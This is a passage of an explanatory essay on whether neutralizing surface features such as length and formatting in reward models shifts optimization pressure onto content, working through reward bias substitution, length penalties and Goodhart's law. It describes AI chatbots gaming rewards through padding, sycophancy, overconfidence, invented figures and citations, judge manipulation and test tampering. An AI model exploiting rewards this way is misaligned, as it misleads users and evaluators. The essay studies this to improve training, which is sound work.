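# Does neutralizing surface features only move optimization pressure onto content?

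## What neutralization removes, and the two views of what follows

Developers train AI chatbots partly on ratings from people, or from AI models standing in for them. The raters compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind of answer that wins. Raters respond to how an answer looks as well as whether it is right, so length, headings, bullet points and a confident tone can win approval even when the content doesn't merit it. Designers can take such features out of the comparison in several ways, but there is disagreement about what happens next. Correct answers may win more often, or the chatbot may learn other ways to win undeserved approval, perhaps through the claims it makes.

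Water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Mount Everest, because the air pressure there is low. Suppose two chatbots are asked for that temperature, and both wrongly answer that water boils at 100 °C everywhere on Earth. One says so in a single sentence. The other uses a heading, four bullet points with the key words in bold, and 200 words that repeat the claim. A rater who does not know the answer and gives the second reply a higher rating has rewarded its *surface features*, meaning properties of presentation that can change without changing what the answer claims. The claim itself is *content*, as is any evidence, reasoning or code in the answer. *Neutralization* is any step that stops a surface feature from affecting the rating, or the reward that training computes from ratings.

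For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) produced answers of this sort by having the language model GPT-4 answer 40 general questions with specified faults, such as invented names, wrong numbers or bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote one version in about 100 words and another in about 50, and Wu and Aji checked by hand that the faults were there. One of the wrong answers about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga.

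Surface and content are harder to separate than the Everest case suggests. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting automatic raters, lists sycophancy as a bias alongside length, verbosity and formatting. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, changes what an answer claims, so it belongs to content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds "concreteness", a preference for specific figures and technical terms. An invented figure can make an answer look polished, but it is also a false claim. If training stops rewarding long answers and starts rewarding invented figures, the problem has moved from surface to content.

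### From ratings to a trained model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three large sets of comparisons as its raw material: 19,600 examples with human judgments of long answers to open questions; 100,000 pairs of forum answers to technical questions, where upvotes decided the winner; and 40,000 conversational pairs, where a model wrote one good reply and one bad reply on instruction.

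Developers then fit a *reward model* to the choices. This is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the raters' choices.

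The data record which answer won, but not why. If longer answers win more often, a score that rises with length will predict the choices well, whether raters liked the length or the facts that came with it. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used test comparisons in which the longer answer won 66% of the time. The fitted score is therefore a *proxy reward*. It approximates the *true reward*, the quality that the designers want but can't compute directly. The two Everest answers have the same true reward but may have quite different proxy rewards.

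Next comes the chatbot. The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. Training raises the average proxy reward but charges for distance from the *reference policy*, which is the same model before optimization:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than under the reference policy. If a policy now always gives answers it used to give half the time, the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Designers include this penalty because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores become unreliable on strange ones.

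This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the starting point of their theory:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the two Everest answers equally often, and the long one scores one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the long answer about 2.7 times as often as the short one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000, so the policy almost always gives the long answer, even though raters would prefer it 73% of the time. Training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO approach this solution through many small updates, while DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

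*Best-of-N* selection does something similar without training the policy. The developer draws N answers from the unchanged model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. Singhal and colleagues tried a simplified version that draws eight answers and keeps the longest, so length is the entire proxy. Lamparth and colleagues used real reward models with 64 candidates per prompt. They point out that always taking the top scorer resembles training with $\beta$ close to zero, a limit that selection reaches only as N grows without bound.

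*Optimization pressure* means how strongly this machinery optimizes the proxy. It can be measured by the KL distance from the reference policy or by N.

### Ways of neutralizing a surface feature

Designers can intervene anywhere along this chain, starting with what the rater sees. One option is to rewrite every answer in a single style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether AI judges favor their own writing by having one model rewrite both answers before judging, in an attractive style in one run and a humorous style in another. But the rewriter can alter the content by dropping a caveat or tidying up a bad argument. Stripping out Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists, is less likely to do this because the words stay the same, though differences in length and tone remain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) isolates formatting in the same way, by pairing Markdown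 with plain prose of identical content.

Designers can neutralize length by matching the answers in each pair. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* keeps only pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one, which is a loose match. For their human raters, Chen and colleagues picked models with similar average answer lengths, but the two answers in a pair can still differ greatly in length. Singhal and colleagues instead balanced the training data so that, at each size of length difference, the longer answer loses as often as it wins.

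Raters can also judge different qualities separately. Wu and Aji asked for independent judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and kept an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, for each. A rater who enjoys the prose can then reward it under language instead of accuracy. This works only as far as the rater can judge accuracy. Someone who doesn't know the temperature at which water boils on Everest may still guess from how polished the answer is. Separate ratings also depend on the rater's attention. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

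A different approach leaves the raters alone and corrects the statistics. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this for a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. The ordinary leaderboard gives each model a strength $\theta$ and fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Li and colleagues added style differences as covariates:

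$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headings, bold elements and lists, and $\gamma$ contains the estimated effect of each difference on voters. Logistic regression estimates the strengths and these effects together. The length entry in $z$ is the difference in length divided by the sum of the two lengths, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

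The regression leaves the votes unchanged. Visitors swayed by bullet points still vote for them, but the regression estimates the average effect of bullet points on votes and leaves that effect out of the models' scores. Li and colleagues concede that the method is observational. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression may attribute the gain in quality to length.

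Where a reward model already exists, the simplest repair is a subtraction:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

$L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ by hand because, they argue, the relation between reward and length keeps shifting during training as the policy's answers change. Lamparth and colleagues subtract 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens in their experiments. Singhal and colleagues add $(1 - L(y)/L_{\max})\,s$ to the reward, where $L_{\max}$ is a length they do not want answers to exceed and $s$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. Multiplying by $s$ keeps the penalty in proportion to the spread of the rewards.

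Lamparth and colleagues put the whole family into one general form:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The function $\phi_i$ measures feature $i$, such as length or expressed confidence. The coefficient on that feature, $g_i$, comes from regressing the reward on all the listed features over a fixed set of answers, the *audit distribution*. On that set, the subtraction makes the coefficient for feature $i$ exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Neither result is guaranteed on the answers the trained policy produces.

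Researchers still usually check a repair on fixed sets. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses the benchmark RM-Bench to compare a concise good answer with a worse one that has extra length or Markdown, and counts how often the good answer still wins. The test for *BiasReducer* uses real votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer lost.

Chen and colleagues wanted to remove the length signal at its source, while the reward model is still learning. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads, on the same underlying network: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. An additional loss term pulls the heads apart:

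$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is lowest, at −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the two heads to use different directions in the network's internal features, and a normalization step prevents the trivial solution in which the quality head has zero weight. After training the reward model, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

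Unlike a penalty, the two-head design does not require developers to choose $\alpha$ during policy training. But calling the head they keep "quality" overstates what it measures. The loss removes correlation with token count in the batches seen during fitting, and Chen and colleagues say that perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve in practice. If raters also favored a confident tone, that preference can remain in $r^Q$.

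None of these steps checks whether the stated boiling point of water is correct. Perfectly neutralizing every surface feature would help by making the two Everest answers tie, so the padded version would no longer beat a plain correct answer on style. But a rater could still believe the false claim.

### The two views as predictions

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same repair, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the one-point gap between the Everest answers consists of 0.6 for length, 0.2 for formatting and 0.2 for confident tone. A perfect length penalty leaves a gap of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the long answer 22,000 times as often as the short one without the penalty, and about 55 times as often with it. That ratio has fallen by a factor of 400, but the policy still gives the long answer 98% of the time.

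Formatting and tone are *residual channels* in this example, meaning that they can still raise the rating without raising true quality after neutralization. *Relocation*, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, is an increase in reliance on other undeserving features after a designer neutralizes one. It hasn't happened yet, since tone is worth the same 0.2 as before. It would happen if the policy moved towards short answers with an even more confident tone.

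On one view, some exploitable channels always remain, and a strong enough optimizer will reach them. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating this in general form. They argue that because a reward compresses many-dimensional human aims into a single number, answers of very different quality must share the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may tie, for example. Hard optimization then pushes the policy into these blind spots. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues call the result an "inevitable consequence" of optimizing a reward compressed in this way. They also describe how reward hacking escalates from verbosity and flattery, through fabricated reasoning, to manipulation of the judge and, in systems that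 use tools, tampering with the tests.

If this view is right, neutralizing a feature helps only temporarily. As optimization pressure increases, the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, should climb back to where it would have been without neutralization, while other undeserving features grow.

The opposing view starts from a claim by Wang and colleagues in the same survey, that policies exploit surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. If ease matters, then neutralizing those features should reduce how much deception training produces. The KL penalty gives one exact measure of ease. Moving all probability onto a kind of answer that the reference policy gives half the time adds 0.7 nats of KL, compared with 9.2 for a kind it gives once in 10,000 tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, a skillfully deceptive answer that rare therefore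 has to score about 0.85 points higher than common padding before training favors it. Under best-of-N, a handful of samples will contain some padding, while finding such a rare answer takes thousands.

The premise does not settle the matter. A capable model might fabricate evidence as readily as it pads, in which case the difference in penalty disappears, and a smaller $\beta$ shrinks every penalty. But the cost view also relies on false content being easier to detect. A reviewer can look up a false boiling point, but has to examine the underlying claim to tell whether a confident tone is deserved.

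The optimistic view predicts that, at equal optimization pressure, the false approval rate is lower with neutralization than without, and stays lower as pressure grows. If that fails, reviewers with a fixed amount of time should still catch a larger share of the wrong answers. Some engineering researchers share part of this optimism. Singhal and colleagues expect that interventions against length should make training pursue other features, and Chen and colleagues want a reward that concentrates on content. Both groups hope for better content, which is weaker than claiming that deception becomes rare.

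Plotting the false approval rate against KL distance or N, with and without neutralization, would test most of the disagreement. The result favors the residual-channel view if the two curves meet at high optimization pressure, and the cost view if they stay apart. Testing only at low pressure would barely distinguish the two views.

### Three claims of different strength

"Neutralization just moves the problem" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

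The mildest claim is that some pressure relocates. Lamparth and colleagues take this position, writing that single-feature repairs *can* redirect pressure. They compare the policy trained on the repaired reward with the policy trained on the original one, checking whether the average level of any *off-target feature* (one the repair did not aim at) has changed and whether true reward has risen. The possible outcomes include clean success, where true reward rises and no off-target feature shifts that shouldn't, and mixed success, where true reward rises despite such a shift. Their criterion counts changes in either direction, so a fall in overconfidence would also count as redirection. A finding of redirection therefore shows relocation, in the sense of a rise, only if the off-target feature increased.

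A much stronger claim is that all of the optimization pressure moves onto content and nothing is gained. Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues argue this. When the survey calls reward hacking inevitable, it means that some hacking will occur, not that the amount is constant. The claim probably owes some of its appeal to the word "pressure", which suggests water in a pipe that must come out somewhere. The comparison partly holds in best-of-N, where the developer picks from 64 candidates both before and after the repair, so selection is equally severe. But that selection can result in a correct answer. To establish that nothing is gained, one would have to show that true reward, or the false approval rate, returns to its old level.

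Another claim is that optimization pressure does more harm where it moves than it did on the surface features designers neutralized. This can be true even if only a little of the pressure moves, because one fabricated source can change a medical decision, while a hundred words of padding waste half a minute of the reader's time. Lamparth and colleagues list harmful substitution, in which an off-target feature shifts and true reward falls, as one of several outcomes. Wang and colleagues also describe an escalation from milder to graver behavior, but they attribute it to growing capability and stronger optimization, not to designers having closed off the milder kind.

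A drop in quality after a repair is weak evidence for this last claim on its own. A length penalty can make an answer worse by cutting useful explanation, without any other feature changing. Lamparth and colleagues classify this outcome separately as overcorrection.

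## How removing one feature shifts pressure onto correlated ones

Hedging makes an answer longer. A chatbot that lacks the boiling point of water on Everest might write that water boils at 100 °C at sea level, that altitude lowers this, and that it can't say by how much. A confident wrong answer fits in one short sentence. A reward for length therefore also favors hedging, even if nobody intended it to. If a developer removes that reward, hedging loses this support, and the trained chatbot may sound more certain even though the developer didn't change the reward for sounding certain.

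Lamparth and colleagues build their theory of relocation on correlations like this one, and the formula for the trained policy shows why they matter. Let $\pi$ be the policy trained on the original reward and $\pi'$ the policy trained on the edited reward $r - g_i\phi_i$, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy. Dividing one solution by the other cancels both the reference policy and the original reward:

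$$\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \propto \exp\big(-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Only the removed feature remains on the right-hand side. If that feature is length, the edit's only direct effect is to make long answers rarer and short answers more common. With a coefficient of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, each extra unit of length divides an answer's relative probability by $e^2$, or about 7.4. But any other traits that distinguish short answers from long ones also become more common. These could include a confident tone or a missing explanation.

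### Measuring what moves

Lamparth and colleagues call the regression coefficient $g_i$ the reward's *linear reliance* on feature $i$. One formula gives the coefficients for all the features:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}\big[\Phi\Phi^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}\big[\Phi\, r\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the list of an answer's features, and both averages run over the audit distribution. The inverse matrix adjusts for features that occur together. If long answers in the audit set also have more headings, length is credited only with the part of the reward that headings can't account for. The result depends on the audit set as well as the reward model, so two developers who audit the same reward model on different answers can subtract different amounts.

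Lamparth and colleagues call a feature undeserving, or *spurious*, if knowing it doesn't help predict the true reward of an answer in the audit set, given the prompt and the answer's other features. Bullet points would be spurious if, among equally accurate and complete answers, those with bullet points were on average no better than those without.

Two differences between the trained policies then describe what the edit did:

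$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

$\Delta_j$ is the drift in the average of an off-target feature $j$, and $\Delta J$ is the change in the average true reward $R$. These values distinguish the outcomes described earlier. True reward rises in a success, with or without relocation. It falls in harmful relocation, where an off-target spurious feature drifts, and in overcorrection, where none does. The classification also includes neutral relocation, where such a feature drifts but true reward stays level. If neither changes, the repair is classified as having no effect.

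Drift is a difference between averages, so the classification misses changes that don't affect the average. A policy that became overconfident on half of its prompts and underconfident on the other half could show no drift in confidence.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration calculated for this text. No experiment produced them, but the formulas come from a model that Lamparth and colleagues solve exactly. Answers have three features: length, expressed confidence and quality. Across the answers that the reference policy gives to a prompt, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the units are standard deviations. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The audit set has the same distribution. The true reward is quality alone, but the proxy reward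 also favors length and confidence:

$$r = 1 \cdot \text{length} + 0.5 \cdot \text{confidence} + 1 \cdot \text{quality}$$

In this model, training shifts the averages but leaves the spread and correlations unchanged. The new averages are $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $c$ is the list of coefficients and $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations. Each feature's new average is its own coefficient plus every other feature's coefficient times the correlation between the two features, all divided by $\beta$, which is 0.5 here. Under the original reward, this gives $(0.5 - 0.5 \times 1)/0.5 = 0$ for confidence and $(1 + 0.3 \times 1)/0.5 = 2.6$ for quality.

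Removing the length term changes the coefficients to 0 for length, 0.5 for confidence and 1 for quality. Mean confidence becomes $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and mean quality becomes $1/0.5 = 2$. Confidence has risen by one standard deviation and quality has fallen by 0.6, so this is a harmful relocation.

The coefficient on confidence is 0.5 both before and after the edit. The original reward pushed confidence up directly and held it down through length, and the two effects happened to cancel exactly. Removing the length bias left only the direct effect, so saying that pressure "moved" from length to confidence is imprecise.

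The same arithmetic shows a weakness in using drift as evidence of exploitation. Drift in confidence equals $-\rho a/\beta$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence and $a$ is the length coefficient that the developer removes, so it doesn't depend on the reward for confidence. Even if the proxy gave no reward for confidence, removing length would raise mean confidence by one standard deviation, from −1 to 0. Under Lamparth and colleagues' criteria, this would count as redirection, although the policy would only have returned to the reference policy's level of confidence. An auditor therefore needs to know the feature's final level as well as how far it moved.

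The change in quality follows a similar rule. It equals $-\sigma a w/\beta$, where $\sigma$ is the correlation between length and quality and $w$ is the coefficient on quality in the true reward, which is 1 here. Changing only the two correlations is enough to produce every outcome in the classification:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Mean confidence, before → after | Mean quality, before → after | Outcome |
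|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 → 1 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Harmful relocation |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 2.0 → 2.0 | Neutral relocation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 → 1 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success with relocation |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 → 1 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 1 → 1 | 2.0 → 2.0 | No effect |
| 0 | −0.3 | 1 → 1 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success |

Where length and confidence are uncorrelated, confidence doesn't drift, even though the proxy still rewards it. Where longer answers tend to be worse, quality rises instead of falling, because the length reward had been pulling the policy towards bad answers. The "no effect" row is a little misleading, because mean length falls from 2 to 0 there. Readers may well prefer the much shorter answers, even though the assumed true reward doesn't increase when answers get shorter.

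Only correlations among the reference policy's answers matter. If length were uncorrelated with the other features in those answers, Lamparth and colleagues' model would predict no drift and no change in quality, however strongly the features were correlated in the audit set. The same reward model with the same repair can therefore succeed with one chatbot and fail with another, and Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that audit-set scores cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

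### Equal penalty or equal distance

Part of the quality loss in the worked example comes from a weaker reward, not from confidence. Removing the length term reduces the reward's standard deviation across the reference policy's answers from 1.53 to 1.12. The KL penalty coefficient stays the same, so the penalty is now stronger relative to the reward, and the policy moves only 2.5 nats from its starting point instead of 4.7.

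A developer can separate the two effects by multiplying the edited reward by 1.37, which restores its original standard deviation. In this model, this rescaling also restores the KL distance exactly, because the distance equals the reward's variance divided by $2\beta^2$.

| | Original reward | Length removed | Length removed, reward rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
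| Mean confidence | 0 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Mean quality | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.74 |
| KL distance (nats) | 4.70 | 2.50 | 4.70 |

After rescaling, confidence rises further, to about 1.37, but quality also rises, to about 2.74, higher than before the repair. The outcome therefore changes from harmful relocation to success with relocation. Rescaling changes only how hard the policy optimizes the edited reward. Removing length without rescaling has the same effect as removing it with rescaling and raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to about 0.69.

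At a fixed KL distance $D$, the averages follow a simple rule in this model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j] = \sqrt{2D}\;\mathrm{corr}(r, \phi_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{corr}$ is the correlation between the reward and the feature across the reference policy's answers. Removing length raises the reward's correlation with quality from 0.85 to 0.89, so each nat of KL produces a larger gain in quality. It also raises the correlation with confidence from 0 to 0.45. Both correlations can rise because length accounted for a large part of the reward.

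Which comparison applies depends on how the developer trains. A developer who leaves $\beta$ unchanged will get the middle column, and one who keeps training until the policy has moved as far as before will get the right-hand column. Many PPO implementations also divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, which partly undoes the shrinkage, but that standard deviation keeps changing as the policy trains. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the rescaled edit as the default, because any drift that remains then reflects a change in the balance of features, not in the size of the reward.

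Removing a feature from the reward leaves uncorrelated features unchanged at a fixed $\beta$, but they can still drift if the KL distance is fixed instead. When length and confidence were uncorrelated, removing length left mean confidence at 1. Rescaling the edited reward to keep the KL distance fixed raised confidence to 1.51 and quality to 3.02, because the larger multiplier strengthens every remaining term, including the undeserved reward for confidence.

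Removing a feature can make the reward slightly more variable. In the row of the outcome table with correlations of −0.5 and −0.3, the length term partly cancels the other two, so removing it raises the KL distance from 2.3 to 2.5. Multiplying the reward by 0.96 restores its old scale. Mean quality is then 1.92, still well above the original 1.4.

These results count against the idea that total undeserved optimization stays constant. If a chatbot's longer answers are *more* confident, with a correlation of +0.5 and everything else as in the main example, removing length lowers mean confidence from 2 to 1, and rescaling raises it only to 1.64. The repair therefore reduces a bias it wasn't meant to fix, even at equal KL distance.

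In the main example, reaching a mean quality of 2.6 would take 3.38 nats of KL if the reward were quality alone. The original policy uses 4.70 nats to get there, so 28% of its movement is wasted on undeserving features. After the repair and rescaling, the wasted share falls to 20%, while the total movement stays the same because the developer fixed it. With other correlations, that share could just as easily rise. The mechanism therefore supports the claim that some pressure relocates, by an amount that depends on the correlations and on how far the policy may move, but not the claim that neutralization gains nothing.

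Because the model's rewards are linear, confidence and quality grow in fixed proportion without limit as $\beta$ falls. The model therefore can't represent a policy whose quality first improves and then gets worse as optimization continues.

### Whether real features correlate this way

The example assumes that longer answers are less confident. Its correlation of −0.5 is invented, but there is some evidence for the direction. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and elaboration. They also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who attached different confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models scored the answers with higher ratings more highly. These findings support the two conditions for the harmful case, a negative correlation between length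 and confidence and an undeserved reward for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also saw confidence rise under a length penalty in their own training runs.

The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Replies that an AI judge labeled as endorsing the poster were on average about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. On that measure, a length penalty would favor sycophantic replies. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link between a lenient verdict and reply length. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of replies.

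Other evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy rises with length. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic but shortened their answers from 877 characters to 734. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy optimized to exploit a reward model's bias toward verbosity also became more sycophantic, and that one optimized to exploit a bias toward sycophancy became more verbose. If the two rise together, penalizing length should reduce sycophancy. Which pattern holds may depend on what the extra words are used for. Padding can flatter, but so can a brief "you did nothing wrong", and disagreeing with someone usually takes some explanation.

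Length can correlate positively or negatively with quality. Hu and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that reward scores rise with length when the added words carry information. Zhang and colleagues found that the long answers models give when uncertain are worse than concise ones. Applying the same length correction to every prompt could therefore improve padded answers but damage those that are long because they explain more.

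### How removing a useful feature lowers quality

In the table of outcomes, overcorrection occurred because long answers happened to be better, although length itself did not add to their quality. Overcorrection can also happen more directly when length is part of what makes an answer good, as when a length penalty cuts useful explanation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true reward is accuracy plus half of length. The proxy is accuracy plus length, so it overvalues a feature that does have some value. Accuracy and length are uncorrelated, and $\beta$ is 0.5 as before. Training on the proxy raises both averages to 2, for a true reward of 3. Removing the length term leaves accuracy at 2 and returns length to 0, so true reward falls to 2. Rescaling to the original KL distance raises it only to 2.83, still short of 3. This example has no other feature for the policy to move to,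 so true reward falls only because the developer has stopped rewarding something useful.

Keeping half of the length term would have been better. At the same KL distance, it gives a true reward of 3.16, the highest this model allows, because the proxy then matches the true reward exactly. But a developer doesn't know in advance that half is the right amount, and regressing the proxy on length can't determine it, because the regression measures how much the reward model rewards length, not how much it should.

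Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The developer may subtract too much of a feature that needed some reduction, or may remove real information about quality that the feature carried, which no rescaling can restore. To tell these apart, they propose varying the fraction of the feature removed while keeping $\beta$ fixed. If some fraction performs better than the original reward, removing all of the feature went too far, and if none does, the feature was informative.

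In the main example, the result of this test depends heavily on holding $\beta$ fixed. With $\beta$ fixed, mean quality falls steadily from 2.6 with the full length term to 2.3 with half of it and 2.0 with none, so no partial repair helps. At equal KL distance, quality is 2.60 with the full term and 2.74 with none, but peaks at about 2.86 when the developer keeps roughly a third. Keeping some of the term helps even though length has no value in itself in this example, because a small reward for length offsets the undeserved reward for confidence and favors answers that tend to be better.

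There is some evidence of overcorrection in reward models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) studied two of the repairs described earlier, balancing the training data by length and giving the reward model separate heads for length and quality. Both weakened the link between reward and length but made the reward model worse at predicting which answer people preferred. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. This evidence is limited because accuracy is measured against human preferences, and people may favor long answers for bad reasons. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from removing the bias that the repairs were meant to remove.

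Real repairs often remove much less than the examples do. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest among the methods it compared. In the main example, the correlation drops from 0.68 to 0.04. A proportional drop in that example would require removing only about a fifth of the length term, which would raise confidence by 0.2 and lower quality by about 0.1. Weak side effects after such a small repair would therefore be little evidence of what a thorough one would do.

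A correction can also fail to reduce the bias it targets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes a direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. Afterwards, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model and didn't change significantly for three others. The developers of these models had already trained them against length bias, so the method may have had little left to remove.

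The relation between reward and length is also nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that it flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a linear correction fitted mostly to short answers will subtract too much from long ones. Lamparth and colleagues construct an extreme case in which raters' preferences include a term for the square of length. If the audit set consists of unusually short answers, the regression assigns length a negative coefficient, and "removing" it adds a reward for length. If the answers are of average length, the same procedure subtracts a reward for length. The first audit set leads to success with relocation and the second to harmful relocation, even though the reward model, raters and reference policy are the same.

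*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how sensitive real training can be to the strength of a correction. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, varying how much of a length correction the reward applied, and tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition. Without any correction, answers became 35% shorter. With the full correction, they became 34% longer and hit the training length limit. Accuracy suffered at both extremes, and no intermediate strength produced a substantial, lasting gain. The paper doesn't attribute the changes in accuracy to the changes in length, so overcorrection is only one possible reason for the loss of accuracy under the full correction.

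## Why stronger optimization makes the remaining channels matter more

When a developer picks the higher-scoring of two answers, a flaw in the score changes the choice only occasionally. With 10,000 answers to choose from, some will contain what the score overvalues, and the top scorer is likely to be one of them. So quality can rise with a little optimization and fall with more, a pattern the linear model in the previous section can't represent.

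### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure stops tracking its goal under optimization. Neutralizing surface features affects each mechanism differently.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only that the measure contains some error. Raters might prefer one of two equally good explanations of boiling points because they like its tone. Picking the top-rated answers then selects partly for tone as well as quality, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", because every inexact measure has an error to select for. Neutralizing tone removes one source of error, which makes the winners better, but their scores still overstate their quality.

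In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes answers outside the range where the measure was accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers always won. Its score keeps rising with length, even after extra length stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and says the extremal one is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. A length penalty can stop the problem for length, but the reward model also extrapolates on the features it still rewards, such as the number of specific figures, and a policy can go beyond the training data there too.

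Careful writers tend to use headings, so headings are a sign of quality in answers that people wrote. But adding headings to a careless answer doesn't make it careful. This is *causal* Goodhart, in which the policy changes the measure without changing the cause it shares with the goal. Taking headings out of the score removes the incentive to add them, but it also discards a clue that was useful before training began. Careful writers also cite sources, and a policy can add invented citations. Citations are content, so neutralizing surface features leaves the reward for them in place.

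*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story from colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A chatbot would do something similar if it learned which kinds of claims raters can't check and made up claims of those kinds, such as citations to out-of-print books. Neutralizing formatting wouldn't discourage this, so the residual-channel view is most plausible here. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not extend to stronger models. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that above some level of capability, a model starts putting effort into making its answers hard to evaluate. They offer a partial argument but say they haven't proved it.

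### A best-of-100 example

For the regressional variant, suppose the proxy reward is quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for quality and 3 for the error. Suppose also that surface features account for 2 units of the error variance and content accounts for the other 1, through plausible false details that raters accept. Perfectly neutralizing surface features then cuts the error variance from 3 to 1.

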